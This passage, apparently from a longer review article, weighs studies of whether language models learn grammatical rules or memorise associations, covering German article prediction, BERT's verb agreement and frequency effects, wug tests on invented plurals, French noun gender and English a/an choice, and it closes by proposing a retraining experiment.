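Errors in the case and gender labels are a smaller problem. When the researchers checked 20 sentences from each of the twelve sets, about 82 percent had correct labels. Genitive labels were the least accurate, and masculine and neuter *des* were often confused. But only one of the 48 articles they checked in the masculine nominative and feminine dative sets belonged to the other set, so mislabelling can't explain the spillover between these two.

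Drechsel and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models may memorise less, because LLaMA, the largest, showed less spillover in some comparisons. The table offers little support for this. ModernGBERT is the second largest model and has the most spillover in absolute terms, and LLaMA's rise in feminine datives was two thirds of its very small rise in masculine nominatives. The encoder also separated the different kinds of input much less clearly in LLaMA than in the German BERT models, so LLaMA's update may be less precise.

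LLaMA is also the hardest model to interpret, because its article predictions come from the component that the researchers added to the left-to-right models. The experiment may not show how LLaMA predicts articles when it generates text.

One of their broader conclusions is unconvincing. They argue that if models don't encode such a small and regular system as a rule, they probably memorise more complex systems too. But a table with twelve cells and six articles is unusually easy to memorise. A rule is more useful to a model when the system is larger, so the result for articles may not carry over.

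### Rare verb forms

Researchers can also study the question by controlling a model's training data. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT from scratch on English Wikipedia so that they could count how often each subject and verb occurred together. They then compared BERT with a simple program that picks whichever verb form occurred more often with the subject. The table gives error rates.

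| | Real sentences, familiar pair | Real sentences, new pair | Nonce sentences, familiar pair | Nonce sentences, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |
| More frequent pair | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |

BERT did only slightly worse on subjects and verbs it had never seen together, where a model that had memorised pairs would have to guess. This is good evidence that it learned something general about number. But its accuracy also depended heavily on how common the verb forms were. In nonce sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2 percent when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5 percent when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

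To test whether frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues removed all sentences containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back a fixed number and retrained BERT. When a verb's singular and plural forms appeared equally often, errors fell steadily as the verb became more common. BERT needed roughly 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural. When the number of examples of the correct form stayed the same, adding examples of the other form increased errors.

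These two effects seem to have different causes. Probes had trouble identifying the number of rare verb forms, so BERT may apply the rule correctly but lack reliable information about those words. When one form was merely much more common than the other, the probes could still identify the number of the correct form, but BERT often gave the more common one a higher probability. Wei and colleagues see this second effect as closer to memorisation.

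A model that follows the rule could produce the second effect too, if it is not quite certain of the subject's number. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the subject is singular, and the plural form is 16 times as likely after a plural subject as the singular form is after a singular one. The odds in favour of the correct singular form are then

(0.90 × 1) / (0.10 × 16) = 0.56

so the model prefers the wrong form. If it is 99 percent sure, the odds are (0.99 × 1) / (0.01 × 16) = 6.2, and it prefers the right one. The numbers are invented, but they show that a strong effect of frequency is compatible with knowing the rule.

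The frequency of nouns may matter less, since it did not predict how well models did in the 2020 study of noun frequency.

### Invented words

A model can't have memorised the forms of an invented word. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko used invented words to test children's grammar, showing them a creature called a "wug" and asking what two were called. Researchers now give language models similar "wug tests", but most of these test word endings, such as plurals, so they provide only indirect evidence about articles.

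In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for the plurals of 174 invented German nouns. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the five most common given by German speakers. Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT scored between 85 and 89 percent, about the same as an average speaker. It scored between 58 and 83 percent on the past tense of English verbs and at most 43 percent on Tamil verbs. In Turkish, its best score on the simplest task was 59 percent.

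The errors suggest that ChatGPT relied on both rules and associations with familiar words. It turned the invented *Ozeak* into *Ozeane*, the plural of the real word *Ozean* ("ocean"). The ending was right for a plural, but ChatGPT had replaced the new word with a familiar one. It also used the endings *-en* and *-s* too often, including in many cases where people preferred *-e*. German speakers extend *-en* and *-s* to new nouns most readily, so the model had learned a real tendency of the language and exaggerated it.

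In *Morphology Matters*, Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) found lower scores for German, 66 percent for GPT-3.5 and 62 percent for GPT-4. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. When Weissweiler's group accepted only the most common human answer, ChatGPT's score in the most comparable condition also fell to 62 percent. People also agree with each other much less by that standard, because German has several plural endings and none fits most nouns.

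The two models in the 2024 study scored an average of 69 percent across six languages. They did best in Vietnamese (87 and 91 percent), which has no inflection, and a language's irregularity predicted their scores better than its amount of training text. But there were at most 23 questions per language, and for most languages only one speaker rated the answers.

A larger and more recent test reached a different conclusion. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with 160 people on plurals in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Apart from BERT, which failed almost completely, the models did about as well as people overall. Four got every Spanish item right, while people averaged about 96 percent. A language's number of speakers, a stand-in for the amount of training text,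 predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did.

With only four or six languages, neither study can show which factor matters more. The newer scores do show that GPT-3.5's poor results are not a lasting limit of language models. But a model can match people's average score without generalising as they do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) used 15 invented Spanish verbs that 107 native speakers had inflected in an earlier experiment. The models learned an irregular pattern, but none extended it as people did.

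The spelling of an invented word can also reveal the answer. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found that models mostly scored above 80 to 90 percent when judging sentences with new English words, even without any examples of the words in training. They probably recognised plurals by the ending *-s*, which is a generalisation, but one that a model can make from spelling alone.

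### Invented nouns with a gender

The closest test to the German article problem uses French. In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) created each new noun by averaging the embeddings of two existing nouns with similar meanings but opposite genders, such as *bague* ("ring", feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). The new nouns have no spelling that could reveal their gender.

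The researchers then gave an LSTM and a small transformer between one and ten sentences with the noun, such as *j'ai vu la ...* ("I saw the ..."), and updated only the embeddings, once. After one or two sentences, both models could apply the noun's gender to a different kind of agreement, for example from the article to an adjective such as *vert* or *verte* ("green"). Memorised associations between articles and nouns could not produce this result, because the models had never seen the noun with an adjective.

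Both models favoured the masculine, as did 25 French speakers in a similar experiment. In the transformer, the update changed the embedding of the masculine article *le* when none of the learning sentences contained it. Learning the gender of one noun can therefore alter weights tied to a particular article, even in a model that applies the gender more generally. This supports the objection that shared article weights are weak evidence of memorisation.

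Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found that language models generalise similarly when choosing between the English "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. In three models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, a single direction in the embeddings separated words that begin with a vowel sound from the rest. This direction correctly classified nearly all the words with misleading spelling, such as "hour" and "university".

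They then created 500 artificial words and varied only their value along this direction. As the value moved towards the vowel end, the models switched from "a" to "an", although they had never seen these words. They preferred "an" at the vowel end less strongly than "a" at the consonant end, probably because "a" is far more common. Kim and Lee call the behaviour "rule-like" but note that it doesn't prove the models apply a symbolic rule.

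Kim and Lee also found that the models choose an article by first predicting the word that follows it, then using that word's first sound. A left-to-right model could choose German articles in the same way, by predicting the noun and using its gender. This mechanism would be a better place to look for a rule in LLaMA than the component that Drechsel's group added.

### A mixture with its own predictions

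Neither of the two original hypotheses alone fits these results. A model that only stored associations would fail on new combinations of subject and verb, and a model that applied a perfect rule would be unaffected by word frequency. To be a distinct hypothesis, a mixture of the two must specify how rule and association combine, and so which errors should occur, because almost any result is compatible with "some of both".

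Wei and colleagues tested one such version, which they call a symbolic learner with noisy observations. It always applies the agreement rule but sometimes misidentifies the number of a word. If BERT worked this way, it would make agreement errors only as often as it misidentified a word's number. That was approximately true for rare verbs, but not for verbs with one form much more common than the other, so this version explains only part of BERT's behaviour.

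In another version, the model weighs evidence from the rule against how common each form is, as in the calculation with 90 and 99 percent. Frequency should then have little effect when the subject's number is clear and a large effect when it is uncertain. If a model had instead memorised some verbs and learned a rule for the rest, its errors would depend on the verb and hardly at all on how clear the subject's number is.

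The same approach would work for German articles. Researchers could choose a set of nouns, remove every sentence in which these nouns are dative, train a model on the remaining text and test it on phrases such as *mit dem Löffel*. If the model uses only a rule, it should do as well with these nouns as with others, because it can learn their gender from the other cases. If it relies only on association, it should fail on them. If it combines the two, it should usually succeed but make more errors where the noun is rare or where another article is much more common with it. Unlike a comparison of weights, this test would give the same result whether or not the model uses shared weights to produce *der*.
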